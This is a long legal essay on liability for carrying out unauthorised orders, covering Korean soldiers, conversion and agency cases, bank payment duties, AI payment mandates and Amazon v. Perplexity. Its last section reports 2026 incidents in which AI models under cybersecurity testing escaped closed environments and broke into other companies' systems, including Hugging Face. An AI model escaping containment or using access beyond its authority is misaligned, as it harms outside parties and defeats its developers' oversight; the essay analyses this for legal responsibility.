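Nobody opened fire on the lawmakers, partly because of officers lower in the chain of command. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who served under Lee, testified that he received the order to bring lawmakers out and told reinforcements not to cross the bridge towards the Assembly. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, also under Lee's command, delayed the special forces' helicopters by refusing them clearance while nobody would tell him what the flights were for. The defence ministry later decorated both men.

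When the court sentenced Lee, it counted in his favour that his troops had used no direct physical force. It gave him only limited credit, however, because it put this down largely to resistance by citizens and to field commanders and soldiers who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Because soldiers had a legal duty to obey, half-hearted compliance was probably their safest way to avoid doing what they were ordered to do that night.

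Even soldiers who had planned nothing, and whom the court regarded as blameless, suffered for obeying. The court observed that their superiors had mobilised them with unlawful orders and that they had then been investigated and tried on suspicion of joining the insurrection. It humanely held the commanders responsible for that suffering as well.

In a related case, the defect was harder to see than in any of these. Prosecutors accused Yoon of ordering drone flights over Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). His defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, received the same reduction, and Yeo's sentence fell from 15 years to 10. A commander-in-chief can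 order secret military flights, but the court considered these criminal because Yoon wanted them for political gain, a motive that a drone operator could not learn from a flight plan.

Kim Yong-dae, the head of the Drone Operations Command, received a suspended sentence, which the appeal court shortened. His lighter punishment looks right for someone further from the plot than the others, though part of the difference reflects the charges. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) lists only Yoon, the minister and Yeo as indicted for treason.

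### A right to object

South Korean law gave these soldiers little help. Article 25 of the act on military service requires a soldier to obey a superior's official orders and states no exception. In June 2026 the defence ministry was working on an amendment, according to *軍명령 거부절차 마련 검토* (김, 2026), a report in the newspaper Segye Ilbo. A soldier would first raise an objection, so that somebody could judge whether the order was lawful, and could refuse it in certain cases. The ministry wanted the objection to come first because it considered the chain of command important.

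This resembles the Italian rule for doubtful orders, and it would work well when a superior has misread a map or forgotten a regulation. It works badly when the mistake or the crime is at the top, because the person best able to answer the subordinate's question is then the one whose power is in doubt. If Little had written to the navy to ask whether he should seize ships coming from French ports, he would have waited weeks for a letter telling him yes. An objection from a sergeant outside the Assembly would have gone up through Lee or Kwak to the defence minister and the president, who had come up with the plan.

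Objecting could still be worthwhile because it causes delay, and Yoon's martial law lasted only a few hours. It also makes a superior put his name to the order, which should make it easier to excuse the subordinate later and to punish the right person. An objection would help a soldier more if it went to a military lawyer outside the chain of command, who could at least read the statute without a stake in the answer.

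Facts are easier to check independently than a superior's legal authority. Walker-Munro discusses orders that rest on advice from an autonomous military system, such as a drone that uses AI, and wants soldiers to check that advice against observers on the ground, aircraft or satellites where there is time. A satellite picture can show whether a building is a barracks or a school. But Little already knew where the Flying Fish had come from, and a satellite picture could not have shown him whether the president had the power to order its seizure.

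## Brokers, solicitors and banks that act on authority that is missing or has ended

Captain Little could hardly break off a chase to ask whether the president had the power to order it, but a broker, solicitor or bank can usually phone to check an order and can refuse it without facing a court-martial. English judges have held some of them liable even when a phone call might not have helped. The courts' strictness depends a good deal on who suffered the loss. They have been hardest on intermediaries whose mistake deprived a stranger of his property, and easier on banks whose customer had chosen the dishonest agent.

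### The cotton brokers

In *Hollins v Fowler*, an 1875 House of Lords case, a fraudster got hold of other people's cotton and sold it to a firm of brokers, who believed it was his. The brokers sold it on to a manufacturer called Micholls, whose workers spun it into yarn. The owners sued the brokers for conversion, which roughly means dealing with someone else's goods in a way that only the owner is entitled to.

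The judges in the court below had split evenly, but the Lords held the brokers liable. Mr Justice Jack (2002), in *Marcq v Christie Manson & Woods Ltd*, quotes Lord Chelmsford's rule that anyone who, "however innocently", obtains and disposes of goods that a fraudster has taken from their owner is liable. The brokers had bought the cotton on their own account, but the rule also applies to someone who disposes of goods for another person's benefit.

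Mr Justice Blackburn, who advised the Lords, was worried about people who merely handle goods for others. He proposed excusing anyone who honestly believes that the person in possession is the owner, or has the owner's permission, and does only what a finder or caretaker could properly do with the goods. A finder can move goods somewhere safe but can't sell them or use them up. So a warehouse can store stolen cotton and return it to the person who left it there, and a railway can carry it from Liverpool to Stockport.

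Blackburn admitted that his test did not settle every case. A miller might grind a sack of oats and hand over the meal before he had heard of the true owner. The owners of the cotton might have sued Micholls's workers, who had spun it because that was their job and who, of all the people in this case, most resemble Caesar's legionaries. Blackburn thought his test would hardly excuse the miller or the workers, yet it would be hard on them to hold them liable. He left the question open, saying he would try to answer it if it ever came before him.

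The contractor whom an AI agent told to empty the wrong storage unit is worse off under these rules than under the law of negligence. He threw away a stranger's furniture, worth $8,000. Blackburn would probably have excused him for taking it to a warehouse, but a finder may not take a stranger's furniture to the dump. The contractor could therefore owe the $8,000 even if he had carefully checked the number on the door against a written instruction.

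An auctioneer's liability can depend on whether he hands over the goods himself. In *Barker v Furlong* (1891), the court held that an auctioneer who delivers goods to a buyer in order to pass ownership is liable for conversion if the seller did not own them, even if the auctioneer did not know. But under *Consolidated Co v Curtis and Son*, from the same year, acting only as go-between in a sale by others is not conversion. Lord Justice Bramwell had earlier given the example of a man who leads a horse into an auctioneer's yard. If the auctioneer finds a buyer and the man hands over the horse himself, the auctioneer is not liable.

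The painting in the *Marcq* case was a Jan Steen, stolen in 1979 and listed on a register of stolen art. Christie's put it up for auction in 1997. Christie's said it had an arrangement with the register to check the pictures in its catalogues and had not been told that this one was stolen. The bidding did not reach the reserve price, so Christie's gave the painting back to the man who had brought it in. The Court of Appeal held in 2003 that an auctioneer who does this in good faith is not liable, according to the Law Gazette's *Marcq v Christie, Manson & Woods Ltd*. Jack thought it clear that Christie's would have been liable if it had sold and delivered the painting. On that view, Christie's liability depended on whether the bidding reached the reserve price, although its checks would have been the same either way.

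That is easier to defend as a way of protecting ownership than as a judgment on the auctioneer's conduct. About a century after the cotton case, Lord Justice Roskill said a hire-purchase company's claim raised the familiar problem of which of two innocent parties has to suffer for a third person's fraud. The owners of the cotton had made no bargain with the brokers, who could at least choose whom they bought from and build the risk into their prices. Blackburn accepted that the law might cause great hardship as business changed, but thought it was for Parliament to change the law.

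### Solicitors for a client who had lost capacity

In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors were acting for the defendant when he became insane, which ended their authority. They did not know this, and they entered a formal appearance for him and made a series of applications to the court. When his insanity was discovered, the court struck out the proceedings. The Court of Appeal made the solicitors pay the plaintiff's costs of fighting the unauthorised defence.

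*Solicitor issuing claim without authority (Collatory Case)* (Hill, 2026) collects the main judgments. Before 1910, lawyers thought that an agent who never had authority was liable even if he honestly believed he had it, but that an agent whose authority had ended without his knowledge was not. Lord Justice Buckley could see "no distinction in principle" between the two cases. A solicitor who acts for a client implicitly promises the other side that he has authority to do so. If he doesn't, he has broken that promise, even if he didn't know and couldn't have known that he lacked authority.

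Courts had enforced this implied promise, called a warranty of authority, since 1857. Reynolds, in *Breach of Warranty of Authority in Modern Times*, points out that it is unusual because it makes professionals pay for purely financial losses without proof of negligence, when they are normally thought to be liable only for carelessness.

The Court of Appeal later justified this strictness on the grounds that solicitors usually know whether they have authority, and that without the rule the other side would have nobody to claim from. The first reason doesn't justify the result in *Yonge* itself, because the solicitors didn't know they lacked authority. The second is better, because the plaintiff had no way to monitor her opponent's mental condition and could not expect to recover her costs from a man who had never authorised the defence.

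The liability is strict, but it has limits:

- An agent can avoid making the promise. Buckley's example is an agent who tells the other party that his principal is abroad and may not be alive. Another of the judges seemed to doubt whether solicitors should be able to do this in court proceedings.
- The promise covers only authority. A solicitor does not promise that the client has a good case or can pay.
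- The outsider should not end up better off than if the promise had been true. If the client was bankrupt anyway, a costs order against him would have been worth little, so the solicitor usually owes little too.

Courts still apply the rule. In *Van Minh v Da Guang Tankers* (2026), a firm of solicitors sued over an alleged collision between two ships. The firm said the claimant's insurers had instructed it, but later admitted that neither they nor the claimant had. It argued that its lack of authority had caused the other side no loss, but the court disagreed.

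The rule could make a business liable for passing on an AI agent's orders. Suppose a customer withdraws an AI agent's permission one morning, but later that day the agent asks a travel agency for 12 hotel rooms and the travel agency books them in the customer's name. If the booking doesn't bind the customer, the hotel may be able to claim from the travel agency, because the travel agency in effect promised the hotel that the customer wanted the rooms. The software itself can't make that promise. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on US agency law that a computer program cannot be an agent even when it serves as an intermediary. But the travel agency could copy Buckley's cautious agent and tell the hotel that the request came from software whose authority the travel agency has not confirmed. The hotel might then ask for a deposit.

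### When the news has not arrived

The solicitors in *Yonge* would probably have fared better under American law. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, a principal's death ends the agent's actual authority only when the agent has notice of it, and the rule on loss of capacity is similar. An agent without notice still has authority, so he makes no false promise when he claims to have it. Gaius used much the same idea to let a Roman agent recover his expenses after his principal's death.

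Apparent authority separately protects the outsider, and under section 3.11 of the Restatement it can outlast actual authority. According to an older American treatise, reproduced in Chest of Books' *Termination Of Agent's Authority*, the principal must therefore notify everyone who has dealt with the agent and anyone else whom the earlier arrangement is likely to mislead. He needn't notify anyone if the agent had authority to do only one thing, because doing it used up the authority.

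A company might withdraw its AI purchasing agent's permission on 1 July, but an old copy of the program might keep sending orders. A supplier that has filled the agent's orders every week for a year, and that the company has always paid, can probably hold the company to an order it receives on 3 July. A supplier that once sold the agent a single desk, under a permission that covered only that desk, has a much weaker case. Protecting the first supplier seems fair, since the company could have prevented the loss with an email.

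A court can also apply apparent authority to software more easily than actual authority, because apparent authority depends on the outsider's reasonable belief rather than the agent's, as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains.

England has a similar rule, but it fits badly with *Yonge*. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a man had let a tradesman know that his wife could buy on his credit. The man became insane, and the tradesman, unaware of this, kept supplying her. When the man recovered, he had to pay. In an article on principals who become insane, Higgins complains that attempts to reconcile the two decisions have if anything added to the confusion. The puzzle is why the husband was bound by what his wife did after he lost capacity, while the solicitors in *Yonge* had to pay for acting without authority. Perhaps the cases differ because the husband had himself encouraged the tradesman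 to trust his wife.

Apparent authority does not always protect an outsider from a limit he could not have known about. In an 1880 case on LawLibrary, a South African legal website, a firm told its brokers to sell no more than 1,000 sacks of meal, at no less than 27 shillings each. They sold 1,500 sacks at 26 shillings and sixpence. The court let the firm refuse the sale. The firm had used the brokers several times before, but only for separate transactions, which did not make them its general agents. The singers who relied on Edison's recruiter did better because the company had given him a recognisable job. A supplier who deals with an AI agent therefore needs to know whether the company has put it in charge of purchasing or has only used it for a few separate purchases.

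### When a bank has to ask

A bank usually has to follow its customers' instructions. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, Lord Leggatt (2023) describes a strict duty to make promptly any payment the customer has authorised, whether or not the payment is wise. He describes an equally strict duty not to take money from the customer's account for a payment the customer hasn't authorised.

Refusing can therefore be as risky as obeying. A New Zealand bank declined to make a payment, saying it reasonably believed that paying would help someone commit a breach of trust. The bank lost the case because its belief had to be correct, not just reasonable, and there was no evidence of any breach.

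The difficulty comes when the agent giving the instruction is robbing the customer. Singularis was a Cayman Islands company that managed the personal wealth of Maan Al Sanea. He was its sole owner, chairman, president and treasurer, and its six other directors had no influence on how he ran it. In June 2009 the investment bank Daiwa was holding about $204 million for Singularis. Over the next few weeks Al Sanea told the bank to send the money to his other businesses. Daiwa did, which left Singularis unable to pay its creditors, and the company's liquidators sued the bank.

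The trial judge found that Daiwa's staff were honest, but that any reasonable banker would have seen obvious signs of fraud. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Singularis Holdings Ltd v Daiwa Capital Markets Europe Ltd*, the judge put Daiwa's liability at $203,739,900 and took off 25% for the fault of Al Sanea and the inactive directors, leaving about $153 million.

Daiwa appealed, arguing that Al Sanea effectively was the company, so the company had caused its own loss. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument. Its *Press Summary of Singularis Holdings Ltd v Daiwa Capital Markets Europe Ltd* (2019) explains that the bank's duty exists to protect customers from people they have trusted. If the law treated such a person's fraud as the customer's own, the duty would be worthless just when the customer needed it. According to CMS's *Supreme Court unanimously dismisses appeal in Singularis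 v Daiwa*, this was at the time the only case in which a court had found a financial institution in breach of the duty.

Earlier judges had explained the duty as a compromise between fighting fraud and letting banks get on with their work. In *Philipp*, Leggatt replaced this with an argument about authority:

1. Nobody sane appoints an agent to steal from him, so authority to sign cheques covers only signing them honestly and for the principal's benefit.
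2. A dishonest agent therefore has no actual authority to make the payment. He may still have apparent authority, because the customer told the bank to accept his instructions.
3. An outsider can't rely on apparent authority if he fails to make the inquiries that a reasonable person would make.
4. So a bank with good reason to suspect the agent must check with the customer first. If it pays without checking, and the customer had not authorised the payment, the bank has paid with its own money.

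Leggatt illustrates the first step with an older case. Sir Harold Reckitt went abroad and gave his solicitor, Lord Terrington, power to sign cheques "without restriction". Terrington used a cheque to help pay for a Rolls-Royce for himself. The sellers accepted it without asking why he was using Reckitt's money to buy his own car, and Reckitt sued them and won.

Under this explanation, a customer who only wants the payment reversed doesn't have to prove that a phone call would have exposed the fraud, which may be very hard to show years later. The explanation also raises a question about the 25% reduction in *Singularis*. If Daiwa paid with its own money, it arguably still owed the company the whole sum as an ordinary debt, and a customer's own fault reduces damages but generally not a debt.

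Peter Watts, a leading scholar of agency law, thinks the duty is too demanding for banks. In his view, they should obey an authorised agent unless they actually know that the agent is dishonest or deliberately avoid finding out. Leggatt answered that the standard of a reasonable banker already takes account of how many payments a bank handles and how fast. An earlier judge had listed other relevant facts, such as the amount, anything unusual about the payment, and how easily the bank could make enquiries. Leggatt's view seems better, because under Watts's rule a careless bank would be safer from liability than an attentive one.

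In *Philipp*, the customer gave the order in person. A fraudster had convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband that he was working with the authorities and that they needed to move their savings to safe accounts. In March 2018 she went to her branch twice and asked Barclays to send a total of £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates. The bank phoned her each time to check, and she confirmed. She later argued that Barclays should have refused because it had reason to suspect fraud.

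The court held that Barclays had no such duty. Mrs Philipp had been wrong about why she was paying, but she had given the order herself, so the bank had nothing to verify. The court left it to Parliament and regulators to decide whether banks should compensate victims like her. She could still pursue a separate claim that Barclays had done too little to get the money back, according to Foot Anstey's *Case Law Update*.

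### Whose order is an AI agent's order?

An AI agent's payment order could count as the customer's own or as one sent by someone acting for the customer. Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent, with a limit of $10,000 per order, tells the bank to send $40,000 to a new supplier. If a court sees the agent as a tool, as DeMott and Kleinberger do, the order is the company's own, and under *Philipp* the bank need not ask about it. If the court treats the agent like an employee, the order is beyond its authority, and the bank must check the order if it looks suspicious enough. Treating the software as a tool, which is meant to keep the company responsible for it, could therefore deprive the company of a protection it would have had if a human clerk had sent the same order.

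A court could avoid this result by looking at why the duty exists. Leggatt thought similar reasoning would apply when a bank has grounds to believe that a customer lacks mental capacity, and he compared the duty to a bank's duty to clarify an ambiguous instruction. Nobody is dishonest in either situation, but the bank has reason to doubt what the customer has authorised, as it does when an AI agent sends a wildly unusual order.

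Someone carrying out an order may also have a duty to stop when they know something that the principal doesn't. An Australian judge suggested this in 1978, giving the example of a carrier who has orders to leave goods on a loading platform and arrives to find the factory on fire. Leggatt did not decide whether the judge's test was correct, but it would be useful for AI agents. A bank that sees an agent pay the same invoice 40 times in a minute can be fairly sure that the customer doesn't know.

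### Putting the limits in writing

Banks could check AI agents' orders more easily if the limits came with the order, and payment companies began building systems for this in 2025. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol that September. It uses records called mandates, which the user signs cryptographically so that anyone can detect later changes. (English lawyers already call a customer's instructions to a bank a mandate, as the Romans did an agent's commission.)

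A cart mandate records that the user approved particular goods at a particular price. An intent mandate covers purchases the agent will make later, while the user is not watching, such as concert tickets that go on sale at midnight. It can set a maximum price and other conditions, and it has an expiry time. A payment mandate shows the card network and the user's bank that an AI agent is involved.

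Visa and Mastercard each announced a programme in April 2025 that gives an AI agent a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent. Visa's programme also lets the customer set spending limits.

These records show limits and expiry dates that were previously hidden in the deployer's settings. Revocation is harder to detect, because a signed mandate is still genuine after the user changes his mind, just as Terrington's power of attorney would have been if Reckitt had cancelled it by telegram. Somebody has to check with a live source whether the permission still stands. A card token makes revocation easier to enforce, because the bank or network can switch it off and the next payment will fail.

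A limit that the bank can read also changes its legal position, because the bank can't reasonably believe that an agent has authority to spend $40,000 when the mandate allows only $10,000. A record of the mandate protects the bank too. If the mandate allows $50 for eggs and the agent pays $31.43 for a dozen, the customer will find it hard to say that he never agreed.

### Who bears a payment above the limit

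Consumer payment rules often matter more than the case law, and they differ sharply between Britain and the United States. Suppose a customer lets a shopping agent spend up to 300 pounds or dollars, and it spends 1,200.

| Account | What the rule depends on | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| British bank account (Payment Services Regulations 2017) | Whether the customer consented to the payment | The bank, unless it can show consent |
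| US consumer bank account (Regulation E) | Whether the customer gave the spender access to the account | The customer, until he tells the bank to stop accepting the spender's transfers |
| US credit card (Regulation Z) | Whether the spender had actual, implied or apparent authority | The customer, if the agent had apparent authority; otherwise he owes at most $50 |
| US business account (Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A) | Whether the bank followed an agreed, reasonable security procedure and any written limits from the customer | The business, unless the bank ignored a limit that it had received in time |

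The British regulations came from a European directive, so EU law has much the same structure. As Leggatt explains, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it. The customer would say that he agreed to only £300, and the bank would say that he had agreed to let the agent's credentials count as his consent. The regulations help the customer a little, because a record that someone used the right credentials does not necessarily prove that he authorised the payment. Britain's newer scheme for reimbursing victims like Mrs Philipp would not help him, since it covers fraud and dishonesty, and overspending by a shopping agent may involve neither.

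The American rule for consumer bank accounts is much harsher. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a customer who gives a family member or co-worker access to his account is fully liable if that helper exceeds the authority given, unless he has already told the bank that the helper's transfers are no longer authorised. Software is not a "person" under the regulation, but the customer is probably still liable for what an AI agent does. If the agent is his tool, he made the transfer himself. If the company that runs the agent counts as the helper, he is liable because he gave it access. Cancelling the agent's permission in a shopping app may not protect him unless he also tells the bank. He would have a better claim if a criminal had hijacked the agent, because he never gave the criminal access.

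Credit card issuers face a similar problem. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The bill came to about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held him liable for it because he had handed over the card voluntarily.

That result is reasonable when the card company can't see the limit, since the cardholder chose his associate and the shops couldn't have known about a private conversation. It is much less reasonable when the bank has the limit in a signed mandate before it pays. A computer can reject a $1,200 payment against a $300 limit almost instantly, while the customer may not be awake to stop it. The rule for American business accounts already works roughly like this, and consumers would benefit from the same protection.

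If the limit is recorded only in the shopping app, the bank can't enforce it, and it would be fairer for the app's provider to pay in the end. British law allows for this in one situation, when the provider is a regulated payment initiation service, a firm that sends payment orders from customers' accounts at other banks. The customer's bank refunds him first and can then recover the money from the provider if the provider was responsible.

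## AI agents that entered computer systems without permission: Amazon v. Perplexity and the incidents of 2026

An AI shopping agent can stay within its customer's spending limit and still have no right to use an online store, because the store's owner usually decides whom to let in. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent was shopping on Amazon at the request of Amazon's customers. During 2026 AI models also entered several companies' systems without any customer having asked them to.

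### How Perplexity's agent shopped

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does. It has an optional AI agent, which the judges called the Assistant. From SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) and a client note by the law firm WSGR, shopping with it works roughly like this:

1. The user tells the Assistant what to look for, say a pair of running shoes.
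2. The user's browser fetches a page from Amazon.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back an instruction about what to do next on the page.
5. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which contacts Amazon again.

Amazon therefore exchanges messages only with the customer's computer, while Perplexity's servers work out the steps. The technology blog Educated Guesswork points out that a browser like this can use the ordinary website, so the customer can use AI there whether or not the site's owner wants it.

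Amazon's conditions require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay in the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent normally identifies itself through its user-agent string, a line of text that tells a website what kind of program is visiting. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block its Assistant.

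Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, gave Perplexity's chief executive this history of the dispute:

- In November 2024 an earlier Perplexity feature was ordering goods through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity itself managed, so customers could have had trouble returning things. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies had agreed terms.
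- In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's agent at work in its store under the name of Google Chrome. Perplexity refused to identify it, so Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got round the block.
- In September Amazon's managers complained again.
- On 31 October Amazon gave Perplexity until 5 p.m. the following Monday to comply. It sued on the Tuesday.

This is Amazon's account. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling. Perplexity is probably partly right. In its letter, Amazon does raise security concerns, including reports that criminals could hijack Comet to steal customers' data, but it also complains at length that the agent bypasses its carefully arranged shopping pages.

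Amazon is the downstream operator here, because it charges the card and packs the goods when an AI agent places an order. It had already decided to refuse such orders but couldn't, because they looked the same as orders customers placed themselves. A duty to check an AI agent's instructions would do little good if the firm can't tell which instructions come from an AI agent.

### The first court's order

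Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The federal Act is a criminal law, but victims can also sue under it. To win, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal trial court in northern California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Search Engine Journal). The order required Perplexity to keep its agents out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems, stop creating or using accounts for the agents, and destroy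 the Amazon data they had collected. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) notes that the judge delayed the order for a week. The appeals court then paused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

Chesney had a good precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Facebook users had willingly given Power Ventures their login details. Facebook told the company to stop and tried to block it, but it carried on. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a site can withdraw a company's access even if users still consent. If Perplexity was in the same position, its customers' permission could not protect it.

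### Why the appeals court disagreed

On 4 August 2026 three judges of the same appeals court cancelled the injunction. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), before considering authorisation they looked at who had accessed Amazon's computers, and decided that the customers had, not Perplexity. They did not choose between the customer's permission and Amazon's refusal.

The Supreme Court has read "access" in the Act to mean entering a computer. The judges in Amazon v. Perplexity considered whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers through its own servers or by using the Assistant as its tool. Its servers never contacted Amazon directly, and the judges thought the Assistant was the customer's tool. They also thought that looking at screenshots and sending back instructions was not the same as entering.

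The Assistant itself could not be the one that entered, either. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges took this to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their view that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

Calling the Assistant a tool doesn't settle who was using it, though. Amazon argued in its complaint, excerpted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025), that trespassing with code is as unlawful as trespassing with a lockpick. With a lockpick, too, we would need to know who used it. Here the customer chose the task and Perplexity's servers determined the steps. If the task is to buy a particular pair of shoes, it makes sense to say that the customer is shopping. If the customer just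 types "sort out my Christmas presents" and leaves the rest to the Assistant, Perplexity's servers are doing most of what we would normally call shopping.

The messages' route also distinguished the case from *Power Ventures*, where the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) adds that the earlier judges had mostly discussed authorisation and had assumed that Power Ventures was the one accessing Facebook. In another case, a trial court had found that a browser extension did not access Facebook's servers when it collected data they had already sent to the user. The Assistant was more active than that extension, but its maker's servers likewise had no direct contact with the site.

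The result under California's statute is harder to defend. That law also covers someone who causes a computer to be accessed, and Perplexity's servers sent the instructions that made the browser open one Amazon page after another. The judges accepted that the state law was broader but said it still focused on the person accessing or causing the access. They did not explain why Perplexity didn't count as one of the causes.

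The judges' most persuasive argument was that Congress was unlikely to have meant to make criminals of people who use an AI browser to shop. If Perplexity was breaking in, a customer who had asked its browser to buy shoes might be guilty of helping. Courts read a truly ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, even when a company sues under it, because the same words apply in both kinds of case.

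The judges also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak, since the harm was largely the risk that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price. But they stressed that they were deciding only about access under the two statutes, on the facts before them. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that a developer whose servers contact the website directly, or that controls its agent more closely, might lose. A second AI company could therefore do the same shopping for the same customer, over the same objection from Amazon, and be liable because its agent ran on the company's computers instead of the customer's. English law is similar for auctioneers, whose liability can depend on whether they hand over the goods themselves.

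### Whose permission counts?

*Power Ventures* resembles a case in which a gym member lends his key card to a personal trainer whom the gym has banned. The member's consent doesn't help the trainer, because the gym decides who comes in. The appeals court saw Perplexity roughly as a trainer who coaches the member through an earphone while the member goes in himself. That trainer hasn't entered the gym, and the ban no longer keeps his advice out. A closer match, though, would be a trainer who could also move the member's arms and legs.

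A customer can authorise Perplexity to act for him, so that he has to pay for what it buys. But he can't give it a right to enter Amazon's systems that he doesn't have himself, and his own right to use his account comes from Amazon, on Amazon's conditions. If those conditions exclude agents that hide what they are, he may be breaking his contract each time he uses one, although nobody has committed a crime.

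The judges said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments added to McCarthy's post where that leaves Perplexity's customers, since Amazon might now have claims against them. He worries that if websites can impose any terms they like, ordinary people may incur serious liability by not checking whether they are allowed to visit a site in a particular way. But he also points out that Amazon said very clearly that it didn't want these visits, and that a website needs some legal right to keep people out.

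A contract claim can be valuable even when the hacking law favors the other side. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles, on the hacking law, but the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Ropes & Gray report that the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

It would be unfair, however, to make customers pay for how Perplexity chose to identify Comet to Amazon. Perplexity knew that Amazon objected, while most customers have probably never heard of a user-agent string. If Amazon did recover money from a customer, the customer should be able to recover it from Perplexity.

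On 18 August Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed a new version of its complaint, which relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's accusation that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the judges. The ruling depended on how the two companies' computers communicated, so a mistake about that could change the result.

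Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon made the familiar complaints that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse could use passwords without seeing them. An Amazon spokesperson argued that shopping agents should respect a store's decision not to take part, just as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's. The comparison is fair up to a point, but customers can avoid most restaurants more easily than they can avoid Amazon.

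### Entry that nobody had asked for

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share models. This incident differs from Amazon's case, in which a customer wanted something from Amazon, because nobody had wanted anything from Hugging Face.

*AI Running Wild* (Romano, 2026) outlines how OpenAI tested its models on cybersecurity tasks with some of their usual restrictions relaxed. OpenAI had authorised the models to work on the tasks inside a closed test environment and had not told them to attack another company. While still pursuing the task, they got out, reached the internet, and entered Hugging Face's systems. In the terms used for human agents, they exceeded their authority. Like the governor of Syria who marched to Egypt, they had a genuine commission and used it in the wrong place.

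Hugging Face reported that someone had accessed internal resources and credentials, and OpenAI later acknowledged that its models were responsible. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its containment, monitoring and access controls, and it accepts that this may slow its research. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. But he told an interviewer he feared that attacks by AI agents would spread without their creators being held responsible.

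Two more developers reported similar incidents. Anthropic said that its Claude models had breached the systems of three companies since April, which happened during testing, according to TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*. Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test because Irregular, an outside firm that runs such tests for Meta, had accidentally given the model access to the internet. Independent Tribune could not get a response from Irregular, so this is only Meta's version.

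### Who carried out the commands?

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs another program to read the commands in that text and run them on a computer. A developer testing its own model usually supplies both the program and the computer. As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI was therefore the developer, the deployer and the downstream operator in the Hugging Face case.

There was no separate subordinate to punish or excuse. The threat of liability can make a courier or a bank clerk think twice about a strange order, but a program runs whatever commands it was built to run. The colonel in Seoul decided on the spot to hold up the helicopters until somebody told him what they were for. A developer has to plan such checks beforehand, for example by making the program wait for a person's approval before it contacts any computer outside the test. Any duty of inquiry in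 these cases is therefore a duty to build in those checks, and it falls on the same firm that set the agent its task.

Other firms' computers did play some part, but the case against them is weaker, and differs from one to another:

- Irregular is the nearest thing to a separate operator. But Meta blames it for setting up the test wrongly, which would have been a mistake even if the model had never tried to leave.
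- Network and hosting companies carry an agent's messages without knowing what they are for. Romano includes infrastructure providers, and vendors responsible for security, among those whom courts might examine. A company that had promised to keep the test closed could well be at fault. One that merely carried the traffic is more like the railway that moves stolen cotton to Stockport.
- The victims' own servers also carried out commands. When an intruder asks for a file and gets it, the server has done what the intruder told it to.

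Javolenus's rule that the owner must sue whoever carried out an unauthorised order looks absurd when the owner's own servers carried it out. Applied mechanically, the rule would require Hugging Face to sue itself. Lawyers who spoke to Independent Tribune thought that a company whose systems an agent had breached might also face claims, and customers whose data had leaked could be among those suing. The fair complaint against Hugging Face would be that its security was poor, but the agent's developer should still bear most of the loss.

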